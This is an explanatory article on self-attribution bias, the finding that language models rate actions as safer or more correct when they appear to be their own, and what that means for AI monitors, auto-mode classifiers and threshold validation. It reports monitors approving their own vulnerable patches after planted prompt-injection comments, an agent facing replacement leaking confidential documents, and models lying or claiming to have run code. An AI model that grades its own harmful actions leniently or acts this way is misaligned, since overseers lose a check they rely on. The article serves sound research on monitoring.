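# When AI developers let models grade their own safety-relevant actions

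## What does it mean for a model to grade its own safety-relevant actions?

A language model grades itself when a developer asks it to judge something it has produced, such as whether a command is safe to run or a patch is correct. The practice has grown along with agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as by running commands, sending email or editing code. A model that rates or flags an agent's actions is called a monitor, and it may well be the same model as the agent. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models tend to rate an action as safer, or more correct, when the layout of the conversation implies that they took it themselves. Researchers call this self-attribution bias.

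Suppose an agent that sorts someone's email receives a phishing message. The message claims to come from the IT department, warns that the mailbox is about to lock, and offers a link for confirming the password. The agent clicks the link, and the developer wants a number from 0 to 100 for how risky that click was. The developer can ask the agent in a follow-up question, or describe the email and the click in a new conversation and ask there. The model gets the same facts either way, but its ratings can differ. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), a short workshop paper, tested 65 high-risk scenarios of this sort and found an average risk rating of 82 when the action was presented in isolation and 61 when the model had apparently taken it.

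### Messages, roles and prefilling

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, which software has divided into messages labeled by role. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, user messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. OpenAI (2024), the developer of the GPT models, defined the assistant role as text sampled from the language model, but noted that the application sets the label, not the model. A message labeled "assistant" may therefore contain text that the model did not write.

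The model also has no private memory of what it wrote. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, explains that by default each request must contain the full conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies, and that developers may write those replies themselves. So when the email agent gets its follow-up question, its evidence of having clicked the link is an assistant message containing a click, which a developer could have written.

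Prefilling means inserting text into a conversation as if the model had written it. Anthropic uses the word only for an assistant message at the end of a request, which the model then continues. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject such requests. Researchers also use the word for whole assistant messages placed earlier in the conversation, which current Claude models still accept. Most experiments on self-grading need only these earlier messages.

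Training probably explains why the assistant slot makes a difference to the model. A model first learns to predict all kinds of text, and developers then turn it into a chat assistant through post-training, which usually trains it only on the assistant's messages. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs of this in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, answers to twenty prompts, some its own and some from four other models. Each answer appeared as an assistant message, as a user message, and without chat formatting. The model's predictions were more confident when the text was its own, and more confident still when the text was in an assistant message. The same model before post-training showed no such advantage for its own text and only a modest effect of formatting. These are older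 models and simple prompts, and confidence about the next word is very different from a risk rating, but the result indicates that a post-trained model processes text differently depending on which slot it is in and who wrote it.

However, the slot doesn't fully determine whether a model treats text as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted opinions that contradicted a model's stable preferences on trivial matters, such as indie games versus blockbusters, and then asked the model whether it had written the text. Claude Opus 4.5 caught between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the kind, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. When models were asked only to continue a doctored conversation, almost none objected. Of fourteen models, only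 Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the foreign text. The models also seem to rely on shallow cues. Some were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded, and stray formatting tags left by the test software changed the answers. A model will therefore usually not comment on an inserted click, but researchers can't assume that it takes the click to be its own.

### Where models grade themselves, and why developers let them

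In the most familiar case, a coding agent writes a patch and the user asks the same agent to review it before merging. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of the problem so far, opens with this example. OpenAI reports that a model already automatically reviews every pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) inside the company, and that it trained this reviewer as part of its coding models gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max. If one of those models also wrote the patch, the reviewer is grading its own work or a closely related model's.

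A rating can also come before the action. When an agent proposes a tool call, such as deleting a directory, a monitor called an action classifier decides whether the call goes through. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes one that reviews each tool call of the company's coding agent before it runs, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that it is the standard setting on several subscription plans. OpenAI's corresponding feature handles requests from its agent Codex to act outside the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which Codex normally works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer "is itself a Codex agent" with a narrower job, but it makes its decision in a separate model call, not partway through the main agent's conversation. OpenAI explains that training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, so it may treat an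 approval boundary as another obstacle.

In a simpler case, a chatbot drafts a reply, and a further prompt asks it to critique or approve the draft before the user sees it. Khullar and colleagues list this among the common uses. The model's verdict still determines what reaches the user, even though the model doesn't delete or click anything.

Self-grading also happens in safety testing, where it is easier to overlook. A judge is a model that scores outputs or transcripts in a test, and it may be the model under test or one from the same family. In a mild example, Wang and colleagues' study of prefilling used GPT-5 to decide whether each model had stuck to its original preference, and checked those verdicts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while other Claude models were among the test subjects. The two judges agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is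 the agreement expected by chance). That is reassuring for a question as simple as which of two options a model ended up choosing. Whether an action was dangerous is more open to interpretation, and so to self-preference bias, the separate tendency to score one's own outputs above others of equal quality.

Developers have decent reasons for this. An agent may take many small steps in a task, and without auto mode, Claude Code by default asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying attention to what they approve. Users also can't start a long job and walk away. So the realistic alternative to a model's verdict is often a tired person who approves everything rather than a careful reviewer.

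Having a model grade its own actions can also save money. As a model works through a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the key-value cache. A follow-up question at the end of the agent's own conversation can reuse those results, whereas a monitor in a new conversation has to process the material again. Khullar and colleagues say this saving and the simplicity of asking a follow-up are what make self-grading tempting. A separate check does cost money. For example, Anthropic has charged for its classifier's overhead on some platforms, though it plans to stop.

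### One click, several ways to ask

In the baseline format, the developer describes the click on the phishing link in a user message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the click appears in an earlier assistant message, and the question about risk follows it. In the same-turn format, the model clicks the link and rates the click in a single reply.

A click is on-policy if the model that rates it also generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or a fixed dataset. A developer can paste a click from any source into an assistant message, so the format doesn't show where the click came from. The workshop paper did this with phishing clicks from prepared scenarios, so its drop from 82 to 61 is an off-policy result, even though the format makes it look on-policy.

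To turn ratings into decisions, the developer sets a threshold, for example by blocking every click that the monitor rates at 70 or above. Recall is the share of dangerous clicks that the monitor catches at this threshold, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to 100%. A lower threshold catches more dangerous clicks but also blocks more harmless ones, and users will tolerate only so many of those blocks. OpenAI chose to give up some recall in its code reviewer because it reasoned that engineers will bypass a slow or noisy tool.

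AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the monitor without reference to any threshold. It is the chance that the monitor ranks a random good case above a random bad one, which on a risk scale means giving the harmless click the lower rating. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Here are made-up ratings for four dangerous clicks and three harmless ones:

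| Case | Dangerous clicks | Harmless clicks | Recall at 70 | False-negative rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 95, 85, 80, 60 | 62, 30, 20 | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Every rating falls by 20 | 75, 65, 60, 40 | 42, 10, 0 | 25% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Only the dangerous clicks fall by 20 | 75, 65, 60, 40 | 62, 30, 20 | 25% | 75% | 0.83 |

There are twelve ways to pair a dangerous click with a harmless one. In the top row, the monitor ranks eleven of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.92. Its one mistake is rating a dangerous click 60 and a harmless one 62. Lowering every rating by 20 preserves the order and therefore the AUROC, but three of the four dangerous clicks now fall below the threshold. A developer who notices can move the threshold to 50 and recover the old recall without blocking any more harmless clicks than before. In the bottom row, moving the threshold to 50 also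 blocks the harmless click at 62, because the monitor has become worse at telling the two kinds apart. Khullar and colleagues found something closer to the bottom row in their coding tests, where the models were too lenient mainly toward bad patches.

### What researchers advise developers to do

The practical advice in *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* has changed since 2025. The abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, advises developers to be careful "when letting LLMs infer they are rating their own actions" (an LLM is a large language model). The abstract of the anonymous submission is less clear. It advises developers to take care "when they are aware" that models are rating their own actions, but developers nearly always know who acted. The problem arises when the model can tell from the conversation that the action was its own. The submission's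 conclusion states this correctly and advises developers to watch prompt formats.

In March 2026 Khullar and colleagues added a warning about testing. Their closing sentence urges caution about prompt formats and off-policy tests where these let a model work out that it is rating itself. Read literally, this is odd, because the complaint against off-policy tests is nearly the reverse. In those tests the model rates somebody else's action, so the bias often fails to appear and the monitor looks better than it is. They are clearer in their discussion of implications, where they say that developers who ask for ratings as a follow-up, despite the drawbacks, should not rely mainly on fixed sets of actions from elsewhere to measure how well the monitor works.

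The 2025 advice was about how to ask the question, and a developer could follow it by changing a prompt. Khullar and colleagues still consider it an easy fix to copy the transcript and the action into a new conversation and ask there. Their newer warning is for developers who keep the follow-up question because it is cheap. Such a developer might test the email agent's monitor on a thousand stored phishing clicks, get an excellent score, and set the threshold at 70 based on that score, even though the clicks the monitor later has to rate will be the agent's own.

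## How much safer do models rate an action when it appears to be their own?

The effect varies a lot from task to task. When a click on a phishing link appeared to be a model's own, the risk rating fell by about 20 points out of 100. On factual questions, models rated their own answers about one point out of ten higher for correctness. On essays about ethical dilemmas, the direction of the shift is unclear for most of the models. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from one project by researchers at Anthropic and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The project produced the 2025 workshop paper and the longer 2026 study, which includes some of the earlier results and adds tests on code and leaked documents.

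### How the researchers measured the shift

The researchers ask for a rating of an action in the baseline format, ask again in a format that makes the action look like the model's own, and subtract the first rating from the second. If a model rates the risk of a click at 90 in a new conversation and 65 in a follow-up, the shift is −25. Greater leniency produces a negative shift on a risk scale and a positive shift on a correctness scale.

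In their baseline prompt for code patches, Khullar and colleagues ask the model how correct a proposed patch is. In the same-turn prompt, they ask it to write a patch and then rate it, and in the previous-turn prompt, they ask it to rate the patch above. All three prompts use the same ten-point rubric, where 1 or 2 means the patch is fundamentally wrong and 9 or 10 means it should pass every test. The ratings barely changed when the researchers tried other baseline wordings, such as telling the model to judge fairly or that another model had written the patch, so an unusually harsh baseline prompt probably doesn't explain the shifts.

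Khullar and colleagues describe the same-turn format less consistently. In the methods section, the model writes and rates the patch in one go, without any inserted text. But according to the limitations section, the patches were generated with a prompt that didn't ask for a rating. If so, the model was rating a patch it had written under a slightly different prompt, and they suspect that this makes the measured effect smaller than it would be in practice.

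Both versions of the study used the same eleven models, although both give the number as ten. Three came from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1), two from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and six from OpenAI (GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5, and the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b). GPT-4o doesn't appear in the ranking of individual models, so it may have been left out of some tests.

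### Phishing clicks, essays and exam questions

The workshop paper *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* includes 65 high-risk and 35 low-risk computer-use scenarios. The drop from 82 to 61 comes from the high-risk scenarios in the previous-turn format, where ratings fell by 20.4 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 22.4). In the same-turn format, ratings fell by 15.6 points. The models gave these ratings without reasoning first.

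The "20% less risky" in the abstract is a drop of 20 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a quarter of the original rating.

The computer-use results also can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of timing. In the baseline format, the model rates a click it might make, while in the other two formats it rates one that has apparently happened. A completed click with no visible damage might seem less dangerous than a proposed one, no matter who made it.

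For the other tasks, the workshop paper counts how often the ratings rose and how often they fell. In the essay task, models rated the harmfulness of texts about ethical dilemmas. In the remaining tasks, they rated free-form or multiple-choice answers.

| Task | Format | More lenient | Harsher | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of essays | Same-turn | 48.4% | 26.6% | 25.0% |
| Harmfulness of essays | Previous-turn | 57.3% | 14.6% | 28.2% |
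| Harmfulness of multiple-choice answers | Same-turn | 70.4% | 21.9% | 8.3% |
| Harmfulness of multiple-choice answers | Previous-turn | 48.0% | 40.8% | 15.2% |
| Correctness of free-form answers | Same-turn | 34.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Correctness of multiple-choice answers | Same-turn | 65.0% | 29.9% | 5.1% |

Leniency is more common than harshness in every row, but the margin varies widely. For free-form answers, half of the ratings didn't change, and the average rise was 0.97 points out of 10. For multiple-choice answers about ethics, the previous-turn format produced almost as many harsher ratings as more lenient ones.

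The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their exact size, because the percentages are inconsistent. The fourth row adds up to 104%. The paper's text also reports lenient shifts in about a quarter of essays in the same-turn format and a third in the previous-turn format, while its table gives 48% and 57%. The text may count only shifts above a certain size, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

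The multiple-choice tests have the most careful design. The model rates every option from 0 to 10, picks one, then rates them all again. If every option's rating rose equally when the researchers presented that option as the chosen one, the cause would be something general, such as anchoring on whatever is in the conversation. Self-attribution bias should raise the rating of the model's actual choice more than the ratings of the alternatives. The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions with no correct answer, so that a higher rating couldn't reflect knowledge of the subject. Models still became highly confident in the option they had picked.

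It is unclear which of the two self-attributed formats distorts ratings more. The workshop paper says in its text and conclusion that the same-turn format does, but its table shows larger effects in the previous-turn format for both clicks and essays. Only the results for multiple-choice answers about ethics match the text. The 2026 study also concludes that the same-turn format distorts ratings more, but approvals of insecure code rose most in the previous-turn format. Developers therefore have no good reason to consider either format safer.

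### Code patches and leaked documents

The 2026 study's coding tasks are closer to what agents do at work. They start from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from GitHub with tests that check whether a patch resolves them. A model receives an issue and the relevant files, writes a patch in a single attempt, and rates how correct the patch is. The researchers then run the tests. Unlike most of their other tasks, these have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the risk.

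Khullar and colleagues use these test results to calculate a separation gap, which is the average rating of the failing patches minus the average rating of the passing ones. This gap shrank when the patches appeared to be the models' own, because the models were lenient mainly toward bad patches. The workshop paper had described a milder effect for essays, where ratings fell overall but their relative order stayed much the same.

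In a second coding test, on security, the researchers planted code comments that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and encouraged a dangerous choice, such as running shell commands insecurely or building database queries that an attacker could manipulate. Hiding instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. When a model followed such a comment and wrote a vulnerable patch, the researchers asked it to rate the patch's security risk or to recommend approving, blocking or escalating it.

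In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times more likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted comment. This is the study's most striking number, but it is easy to overread because it comes from a single setting and is only a ratio. Approvals could have risen from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would call for very different responses. Still, every patch in this test contained a vulnerability, so each additional approval was a mistake.

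The remaining tests concern agents that use a computer or handle email. For the computer-use tests, the researchers expanded the phishing scenarios to 200. Half are phishing or scam emails, and the rest include fake technical support, malware pop-ups and legitimate system notifications. The actions in these scenarios are all off-policy. The email tests are on-policy and use an existing set of scenarios about misbehaving agents. An assistant working through a company's email learns that it may be replaced, and it is able to forward confidential documents to outsiders. The researchers then compared how it rated the leak in each format.

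Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format and at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own. (The study's list of models has Opus 4.1, so one of the two names may be a mistake.) A monitor that makes this error would approve the actions it is meant to stop. In their post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Khullar and colleagues add that such reversals are "not frequent". Reversals toward harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer. This imbalance matters because, if the format made no difference, random noise should make a leak's rating about as likely to go from 0 to 10 as from 10 to 0.

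A reader of the post pointed out that, even in the baseline format, nearly all the other monitors appeared to score GPT-5's code patches lower than patches from GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. The reader wondered whether the task was too easy or the ratings carried little information. The baseline ratings did separate passing patches from failing ones, so they carry some information, but the reader's doubt is a good reason not to take small differences between models seriously.

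#### Does more reasoning help?

Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning in the code risk task. Allowing more tokens did not consistently reduce the model's bias toward its own actions.

They conclude that reasoning does not mitigate the bias, which is a broad claim for an experiment on one model and one task. They also mention that the bias sometimes weakened as the reasoning got longer. They suggest that long reasoning makes the interaction more off-policy, so the action looks less like something the model has just done. Developers can't count on longer reasoning to fix the problem, but it may help in some settings that nobody has tested yet.

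### Did most models go easier on their own essays?

Both versions of the study include a ranking that seems to contradict their main claim. It lists ten models by their average shift on the harmfulness of essays. Three have positive numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku (+0.74), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.54) and gpt-oss-20b (+0.10), and the other seven range from −0.15 for GPT-5-mini to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. According to the caption in the 2026 version, a high number means more self-attribution bias, and both versions label the bottom of the list as the most self-critical. If those descriptions are right, seven of the ten models were harsher on essays that appeared to be their own, and the average over all ten is about half a point toward harshness.

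This is hard to reconcile with the counts in the workshop paper, where lenient shifts on essays outnumber harsh ones by almost four to one in the previous-turn format. Both could be true if the harsh shifts were rare and very large, but a sign error seems more likely. Elsewhere, the researchers subtract the baseline rating from the self-attributed one, so a negative number on a harmfulness scale means leniency. If they did the same here, the labels are reversed and seven of the ten models were lenient. The observation in the 2026 study that smaller and open models tend to shift more also fits a sign error, because the two largest numbers in the ranking belong to Gemma 3 27B, an open model, and GPT-5-nano, a small one.

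The sign explanation is an inference, and the published labels support the opposite reading. Either way, the direction of the effect varied between models. At least three of the ten became harsher on average, or seven if the labels are right. The abstract for *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* on the NeurIPS website therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the bias "robust across domains". The submission itself more cautiously describes the effect on free-form answers as smaller and less consistent than the effect on harmfulness ratings.

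Khullar and colleagues attribute the weak results on essays and exam questions to off-policy testing, writing that the bias is usually stronger when a model rates something it actually generated. This explanation would support their main claim, but the earlier workshop paper states that the texts in every task except computer use came from the models that rated them. The ranking is identical in both versions. If the workshop paper's description is correct, the essays were on-policy and the explanation fails.

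### How the choice of cases affects the numbers

The researchers rated only some of the actions that came up. Each of their choices about which to include is defensible, but the resulting averages aren't estimates of what would happen in ordinary use.

The security test included only patches in which the model had followed the planted comment. This suits a study of how monitors handle dangerous code, and the filter can't create a difference between formats by itself, because the same patches appear in each. But the results apply only to cases where an agent has fallen for an attack. If a model follows the comment in one issue out of twenty and then approves half of the resulting patches, it approves vulnerable code in 2.5% of all issues, although the approval rate in the test is 50%. Different models also fall for different comments, so each is tested on its own set of patches, and a larger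 shift in one model may partly reflect the patches it happened to write. And because the test includes no harmless patches, it can't show whether a monitor has become worse at spotting danger or more lenient toward everything.

For the correctness test, the researchers chose issues that an older model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, had failed to solve, because these were likely to produce plausible but wrong patches. The models inflated ratings mostly for wrong patches, so a set with many of them will show a larger average shift than ordinary programming would.

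The computer-use tests leave out a different group, the cases in which a model refused to accept that it had clicked the link or took a safer action instead. The researchers had little choice but to exclude these cases, because there was no rating of the original click to compare. Yet these are probably the cases in which the model recognized the danger most clearly, so excluding them very likely makes the models look more lenient than they were. In a hypothetical set of 100 scenarios, if ratings fell by an average of 25 points in 80 and the other 20 were excluded, the reported drop would be 25 points. Counting those 20 as no change would reduce it to 20.

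On the other hand, the drop might be larger for a model that had really clicked the link. The researchers supplied the clicks in these scenarios, and a model that suspects this has less reason to defend them. It is hard to tell which of the two errors is bigger, so the 20-point figure could be too high or too low for a working email agent.

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tests resembles a long working session. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps, and its software may replace older messages with a summary to save space. When the agent is asked about a folder it deleted, the deletion may be far back in the conversation or appear only as a line in the summary. The bias could fade with distance, or it could grow as the agent builds on its earlier decision. The researchers also had limited opportunity to study seriously harmful actions that models took without a setup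 designed to provoke them.

### Do other studies and newer models show the same effect?

Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), an independent study from the same period, supports the idea that a text's place in the conversation changes how critically a model treats it. Tsui gave models the same error either in a user message or at the start of their own reply. In one example, a model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but ended its turn without correcting it when the claim appeared to be its own. The "blind spot" is the share of its success rate that a model loses when the error is its own. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

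The models had not made these errors themselves, and they had to correct them rather than rate them. Tsui also tested errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This much smaller effect suggests that models miss most of their natural errors because they can't recognize them however they are presented, and that authorship explains a smaller share of the misses.

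All the models in the self-attribution study are now at least a year old. The latest Claude Opus model it tested was Opus 4.1. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, and the accompanying *System Card* (2026), a report on safety and capability tests, describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. There seems to be no direct replication on a model from 2026, although a few studies cover related questions.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found little difference between reviewing in the same conversation and in a new one. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The model then looked for errors, either in the conversation that had produced the work or in a new one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines recall (the share of planted errors found) with precision (the share of reported errors that are real). The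 new conversation scored 28.6% and the original conversation 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The reviewer in the original conversation found slightly more of the planted errors, 28.3% against 27.1%, but also raised more false alarms. A lenient reviewer should report fewer of both.

A second review in the original conversation had an F1 of 21.7%, clearly worse than a review in a new one. Staying in the same conversation may therefore make reviews less accurate, but the effect isn't the simple leniency seen in the phishing tests. The study is small and has had problems with its records. Song first reported that a review in a new conversation clearly outperformed a single review in the original one, then withdrew that claim after finding that one run's results might not be genuine model output. The planted errors also weren't the model's own, so the study could miss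 a bias that appears only when a model reviews its own work.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closer to the follow-up question that a developer might ask. It tests whether monitors can detect misbehavior in conversations with the open model Qwen3.6-27B, such as lying under pressure, claiming to have run code that it never ran, or cheating on a programming task. Asking Qwen itself in a follow-up gave an average AUROC of 0.776, while having a different model read the transcript gave 0.828. The result fits the earlier findings and, unlike the phishing clicks, concerns things the model really did. But the outside monitor was also the more capable model, so it might have done better in any format. The questions were also more about honesty than risk, and a model that lied to a user may repeat the lie for reasons other than rating its own actions too kindly.

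Some newer models appear to show almost no favoritism when the prompt only states who wrote something. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model or Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed the rating by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found an average shift of zero across 108 ratings of cybersecurity plans labeled as the evaluator's own. But Khullar and colleagues found that such statements also had little effect on older models, which became much more lenient when the action appeared in an assistant message. A newer model could therefore show no favoritism in these tests and still rate its own action more leniently when a developer asks about it in a follow-up question.

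## Why can a test on stored examples miss the problem?

Developers often test a monitor on actions collected in advance, which may come from other models, people or a script. Self-attribution bias is usually strongest when a model rates an action it generated itself. A monitor can therefore get an excellent score in the test and still be too lenient when it grades its own model's actions in deployment.

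### How developers usually validate a monitor

The developer starts with a fixed set of actions labeled as dangerous or harmless. The monitor scores each action, and the developer picks a threshold that meets some target, such as catching 93% of the dangerous actions or blocking at most 1% of the harmless ones. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* follows this procedure for a monitor that reads a model's internal activations rather than its text. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat data, the monitor caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the tests.

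The threshold depends on the examples used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which concerns detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), warns that a threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts may give a very different rate of false alarms on real users' messages. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured such a failure on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. A threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.67% of them in the final test. If the final test cases had been like those used to set the threshold, a rate that high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. In both examples, the problem is a difference between the cases used to set the threshold and the cases it is applied to. Self-attribution bias can make a threshold unreliable even if the live actions look just like the stored ones, because the monitor's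 ratings also depend on who took the action.

Anthropic tested the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on three sets of actions. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions, and misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts and 17% of the real cases, and Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". Self-attribution probably doesn't explain this gap, because the classifier doesn't answer as a follow-up in the agent's conversation and the two sets contain different kinds of action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Still, a developer who had only the synthetic set would have expected about a third of the miss rate found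 on the real cases.

### Models rating each other's work

To test whether the bias depends on who actually generated the action, Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and each other's patches. They arranged the results in grids, with a row for each rating model and a column for each model that wrote patches. Each cell gives the average shift in rating between the baseline format and a self-attributed one. In the diagonal cells, a model rates its own patches.

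The shifts occurred mostly when models rated their own patches, both for correctness and for security risk. Khullar and colleagues found a similar pattern when models rated the harmfulness of stories based on moral dilemmas from Reddit. However, some models also became more lenient toward other models' stories or insecure patches.

A developer who tests a model only on patches written by another model doesn't measure how well it rates its own. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a cheap follow-up question works as well as a new conversation. On the other model's patches, the two formats will often perform about equally well, so the developer may choose the follow-up question and then use it to have the agent rate its own patches.

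It is less clear why the shift shrinks off the diagonal, where a model rates another model's patch. The methods section says the researchers placed that patch in an assistant message, as if the rating model had written it, but the appendix says they told the rating model that another model had generated it. If they did, that statement might have removed some of the leniency. Such statements made little difference in the baseline format, but they could have a different effect when the patch is in an assistant message. A developer who pastes in a stored patch without saying who wrote it might therefore see a larger shift than the grids show.

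Models may also recognize text they didn't write. Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which earlier assistant messages described serious misbehavior, then asked whether they had written those messages. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered no in 88% of cases. In a more controlled test on 2,772 items, Opus 4.6 separated original assistant messages from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80. Opus 4.5 did well on coding runs but was close to guessing on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Style also mattered, since Anthropic's models detected tampered reasoning much more often after a different model had rephrased it. Pasting stored actions into assistant messages is therefore an unreliable substitute for having the model act, and asking another model to tidy up the transcripts could make it less reliable.

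### What the AUROC figures compare

For code correctness, Khullar and colleagues report an off-policy AUROC of 0.99 in both self-attributed formats. The on-policy AUROC was 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format.

At 0.99, the monitor puts about one in 100 pairs of a passing and a failing patch in the wrong order. The rate is 11 in 100 at 0.89 and eight in 100 at 0.92. With 50 passing and 50 failing patches, there are 2,500 pairs, so the number in the wrong order rises from 25 to 275 at 0.89 or 200 at 0.92. Some of these may be ties, which are common when the ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 10 and which each count as half an error.

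However, Khullar and colleagues describe the comparison in two ways. In the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the monitor for all these figures. In the plot's caption, GPT-5 rates its own patches in the on-policy condition, and Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches in the off-policy condition. If the caption is right, the two conditions used different raters, and part of the drop might only reflect that Sonnet 4 judges code better than GPT-5. If the main text is right, Sonnet 4 rated different patches in the two conditions, and its own failures might have been harder to tell from its successes.

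Elsewhere, the study reports the 0.99 as the on-policy baseline, where the model was shown its own patches in a new conversation. The comparison would be cleaner if the same model rated the same patches in every format. It would then show that the self-attributed formats make the monitor worse, but not that a test on someone else's patches would miss the problem. The same-turn off-policy figure is also puzzling. According to the methods section, the study presents no such results, partly because reasoning models don't allow the necessary prefilling.

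The grids cover many pairs of models, so they are better evidence that stored tests can miss the bias. But they contain average shifts, which don't show how many dangerous actions a monitor would miss. Khullar and colleagues could calculate AUROC only for code correctness, where software tests supplied the right answers. They suspect that the other tasks would show a similar drop.

### The bias also appeared on stored phishing clicks

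The main exception is the set of 200 computer-use scenarios. The researchers supplied all the actions, yet the models still rated an action as less risky when it appeared to be their own. The abstract of *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* describes the models as "forced to click" the phishing link. A caption in the 2026 study calls the computer-use results on-policy, but its methods and limitations sections both make clear that the models did not generate these actions.

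A developer could therefore have found this bias with stored clicks, but only by asking the model about them both in a follow-up and in a new conversation. Testing them only in a new conversation would not have shown how the model answers in a follow-up.

Tsui tested models on errors inserted into their own replies and on the same errors coming from the user. On one set of math problems, the models used 179.5% more words that signal a correction when the errors came from the user.

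Clicks and patches may differ because a patch can run to many lines and have a style the model recognizes, while a click contains almost nothing that could identify its author. This is speculation, and the study has no on-policy version of the phishing test to check it against.

### How a good threshold becomes a bad one

In a hypothetical example, a monitor rates the risk of actions from 0 to 10. In the stored test, its ratings of dangerous actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 8.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold of 6 catches 93% of these actions, so the developer deploys the monitor with that threshold.

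When the monitor rates the agent's own dangerous actions, the average rating falls to 6.1 and the spread stays the same. The threshold is now almost equal to the average, so the monitor catches only 53% of the dangerous actions. The table also includes harmless actions, with an average rating of 3.0 and the same spread, and assumes that the bias doesn't affect their ratings.

| Assumed example | Stored test | Live actions |
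|---|---|---|
| Average rating of dangerous actions | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Average rating of harmless actions | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Dangerous actions caught at a threshold of 6 | 93% | 53% |
| Dangerous actions missed, per 100 | 7 | 47 |
| Harmless actions blocked at a threshold of 6 | 2% | 2% |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The AUROC falls only from 0.99 to 0.93, but the monitor misses almost seven times as many dangerous actions. Lowering the threshold to 3.9 would bring the catch rate back to 93%, but it would also block 27% of the harmless actions, which few users would put up with.

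The developer might not notice the problem from the number of blocked actions either. If 10 of every 10,000 live actions are dangerous, the developer would expect about 237 blocks based on the stored test and would see about 233. Nearly all of these are false alarms, so four missing blocks don't stand out.

The assumed drop is about as large, relative to the scale, as the one measured for phishing clicks, but the phishing drop already appeared on stored actions. No published experiment seems to have measured how much further a deployed monitor's catch rate falls on live actions, so the 47 misses illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what would happen with a real agent.

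### What a sound validation set needs

The actions in the test should come from the model that will be deployed as the agent, though they can be saved and reused. Khullar and colleagues saved patches that a model had generated and reused them in the previous-turn tests, and the bias still appeared. But a saved collection goes out of date when the developer changes models. If Claude Opus 5 replaces Opus 4.8, the saved actions are another model's work, and the test may again miss the bias.

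The test should also present each action to the monitor the way the product will. If the product uses a follow-up question at the end of a long session, the test should do the same, with the same system message and formatting. Repeating the test in a new conversation is still useful, because comparing the results shows how much worse the monitor performs with the follow-up question.

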